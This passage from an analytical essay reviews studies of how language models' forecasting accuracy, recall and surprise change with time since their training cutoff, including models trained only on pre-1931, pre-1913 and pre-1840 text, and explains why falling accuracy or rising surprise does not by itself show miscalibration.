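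These results show uncertainty moving in the right direction, but they don't show whether it moves by the right amount, because Dhingra and colleagues did not compare the probabilities with outcomes. They describe this part of their work as qualitative, and note that entropy depends on the number of possible answers as well as on the model's confidence. Most of the years have now passed, so someone could score the old models' forecasts. None of the models predicted any of the facts that changed in 2019 and 2020. The year labels helped only by making the model retain the facts that hadn't changed.

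### Whether accuracy falls

Dai and colleagues found that accuracy declined steadily on questions they generated from daily news. Between the start of 2020 and the end of 2024, average accuracy across eight models fell from 65% to 51% on true-or-false questions and from 58% to 52% on questions with four options. The table gives yearly accuracy on the true-or-false questions for four of the models.

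| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 62.9% | 60.1% | 59.4% | 57.1% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 65.1% | 64.2% | 62.4% | 58.7% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 69.7% | 66.4% | 60.4% | 60.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 81.2% | 79.9% | 78.1% | 74.4% | 64.3% |

Much of this decline has little to do with forecasting. For most of these years, the models' training data could have included the answers, so the early scores partly reflect memory. Dai and colleagues also counted refusals as wrong answers. Mixtral refused to answer 14% to 28% of the time, which helped lower its true-or-false accuracy to 36% in 2024, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

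GPT-3.5 has the longest record after its cutoff. Between 2022 and 2024, its accuracy fell by 3.3 points on true-or-false questions, with a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, and by 1.3 points on four-option questions, which could be chance. This decline is slow, given that the model's information was more than three years old by the end of the period. GPT-4's accuracy on four-option questions fell much faster, from 67% in 2022 to 52% in 2024, but its cutoff falls within that period, so much of the drop probably occurred because it could no longer rely on answers remembered from training.

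Missing news explains only part of the decline. When Dai and colleagues gave the models the article containing the answer, accuracy rose to around 90%, but most models still did worse on later questions. The researchers attribute this to outdated representations of language. The later questions may also have been harder, since a different pair of models generated the questions from October 2024. The decline also sped up around September 2021 for all the models, whatever their cutoffs. Dai and colleagues suspect this is because training collections contain unusually large amounts of text from before that date.

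In contrast, Yuan and colleagues found no clear relation between accuracy and time since the cutoff on their Metaculus questions. They tested older and smaller models, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and most of these could hardly forecast at all, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The samples were also small. GPT-2 had 401 yes-or-no questions over about seven years, or 57 a year if they were evenly spread. The standard error for one year's accuracy is then nearly 7 percentage points, which is too large to detect a decline as slow as GPT-3.5's.

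The two studies are therefore compatible. Recent models probably forecast somewhat better soon after their cutoffs than later. Zhang and Stadie found the same pattern when they compared models with the crowd on questions that none of the models could have memorized.

Falling accuracy on later events doesn't tell us about calibration, because even an ideal forecaster would become less accurate. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 65% to 51%. If its average confidence also falls to 51%, it may still be perfectly calibrated. If its confidence stays at 65%, it has become overconfident by 14 points. Dai and colleagues recorded only the models' answers, and Yuan and colleagues didn't compare confidence with outcomes, so we can't tell from either study which of these happened.

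### False memories

A stale model may also be wrong about how things stood at its cutoff. Suppose a country had no minority government when the training data ended, and the correct probability that it has one the following month is 3%. A model that has learned this state correctly and forecasts 3% has an expected Brier score of 0.03. A model that lacks the information and gives the base rate of 30% has an expected score of 0.10, and one that has wrongly learned that there was a minority government and gives 93% has an expected score of 0.84.

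*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* finds the same order in real models. The researchers asked four models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) what they remembered about 1,300 Polymarket questions that closed in 2023 and 2024. For each question they studied, they found the ten most similar past questions and checked how well the model remembered those. Replacing one partly correct memory among the ten with a wrong one was associated with a Brier score about 0.020 higher (worse), compared with about 0.007 for a missing memory.

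The paper presents these results as evidence about forecasting, but its main analysis uses questions that had resolved by the end of 2024. The models' stated cutoffs are in late 2024 and early 2025, so the models may have recalled those outcomes from training too. The figures for wrong and missing memories seem to come from the same questions. A model with poor memory of one topic would then score badly on all the old questions about that topic, whether or not it could forecast.

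In a separate analysis of questions that were still open, models that recalled similar past questions better gave forecasts closer to the market price, but the effect was less than half as large. It disappeared when the researchers compared different questions within a topic instead of different models on the same question. Distance from the market price is also an imperfect measure of error for a model with an old training cutoff, because traders have read news published since then.

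The study doesn't vary the time since the cutoff. In the minority-government example, a false memory should matter less as time passes. After two years, a forecaster who wrongly remembers a minority government should give a probability of 36%, compared with 28% for one who remembers correctly. The mistake then adds only 0.006 to the expected Brier score. If false memories still caused large errors after two years, the model would be treating old information as current.

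### Models trained on old text

Researchers could use models trained only on old text to study what happens to forecasts over decades. So far they have mainly measured these models' surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a text. Dividing surprise by the length of the text makes long and short descriptions comparable. An increase of 0.2 bits per byte over a description of 100 bytes means that the model gives it a probability about a million times lower.

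In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They measured the model's surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Average surprisal rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

One would expect a plateau if the model's knowledge of the world in 1930 gradually became irrelevant, leaving only general knowledge. But leaked text from after the cutoff may have affected the shape of the curve. The model has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, which would lower its surprise at events of the 1940s and make the rise appear later than it should.

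*A Language Model from 1913* repeats the test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. The probabilities that its own model, trained on text from 1700 to 1913, assigned to the event descriptions fell around the model's cutoff. Other models trained on old text showed the same drop. A modern Llama model did not, so the later events were not simply harder to describe.

### New events or new words

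The comparison with Llama can't show whether the old models' surprise came from the events or the language. A description of a satellite launch contains words that someone in 1913 would rarely or never have read, whereas Llama's training data covers both the words and the events. Wikipedia describes all periods in similar modern prose, so general style alone probably doesn't explain a rise in surprise at the cutoff. But the names of countries, machines and organizations change from one period to the next, and this could contribute to the rise.

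The wording of a question can greatly affect a model's accuracy even when the subject is timeless. The same researchers took multiple-choice questions about everyday activities such as cooking and fishing and used another model to rewrite them in the style of around 1800. The 1913 model's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Removing questions on modern subjects, without any rewriting, had almost no effect on either model's accuracy.

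Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, reduces this problem by using literary Chinese, which changed slowly. Lüshi-1840 is a model trained on 12,262 books selected as written before 1840. Liu tested it on a history of the Qing dynasty, compiled between 1914 and 1927, that describes events year by year from 1645 to 1911. The same work therefore covers events before and after the cutoff, in much the same style.

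Liu divided the model's surprise by that of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model. The ratio was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, an increase of 38%. The increase was 40% when Liu used only the chapters drafted by a single compiler. The same ratio barely changed for four other modern models.

But surprise also rose, by 9% to 20%, in models trained on old Chinese text without an 1840 cutoff. To find out how much the missing years contributed, Liu trained smaller models on different selections of books. One used the same books as Lüshi-1840, and another added later material, mostly court records from 1821 to 1911, which made up only 2.7% of the total.

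| Training text | Increase in relative surprise, events up to 1820 to events after 1840 |
|---|---:|
| Books written before 1840 | 33% |
| The same books and later records | 16% |

For every decade from the 1360s to the 1810s, the two models' surprise differed by no more than 2%. The difference grew in the 1820s, when the added records begin. Another check comes from an earlier version that Liu had trained without the records of 1821 to 1861 because of a processing error. Its surprise was 5% to 10% higher for events from the 1820s to the 1850s, but not for events of other decades.

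About half of the rise therefore came from missing records of the period. Liu doesn't attribute the other half to a single cause. The added records cover the later years thinly, and Qwen may have learned late Qing history especially well. Familiarity with official prose also matters. A third model, trained on books from before 1644, was 17% more surprised by events after 1840 than the model trained on books up to 1840, although neither was trained on text about those events.

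Even the first half may not reflect knowledge of events, because the compilers of the history drew on the same court records that Liu added, and the larger collection therefore contains many of the history's phrases. About 12% of the six-character sequences in the later part of the history also appear in the larger collection. For the smaller collection, the figure is 2% to 4% for most of that period. The comparison rules out a general change in language as the whole explanation, but it can't separate knowing what happened from having read similar sentences.

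### Surprise is not miscalibration

Rising surprise would not show poor calibration even if language had never changed. In the minority-government example, the perfectly calibrated forecaster's average surprise rises from 0.25 bits one month after the cutoff to 0.83 after twelve. For the forecaster who never changes 93% and 3%, it rises from 0.25 to 1.38. Testing calibration requires comparing this actual surprise with the average each forecaster should expect given its own probabilities. After twelve months, the first should expect 0.83 bits, which matches its actual surprise, while the second should still expect only 0.25. None of the three studies of old-text models makes this comparison.

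Lists of historical events also leave out everything that could have happened but didn't. Editors choose events because they were important, and often because they were unexpected. A very good forecaster in 1930 would rightly have given most events on such a list a tiny probability.

To test calibration, researchers would have to ask the old models about rival outcomes described in equally familiar words, such as two parties that might win the same election, or a wheat price above or below a given level. The effect of changes in language would then mostly cancel out, and researchers could use the methods for turning text likelihoods into event probabilities. Elections and commodity prices since 1913 would provide thousands of questions about events from a few months to a century after the cutoff.

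The researchers would also need to measure elapsed time from the right date. Lüshi-1840's surprise starts to rise clearly in the 1820s, because the court records in its training text end in 1820. An evaluator who counted from 1840 would understate the age of its information by twenty years.
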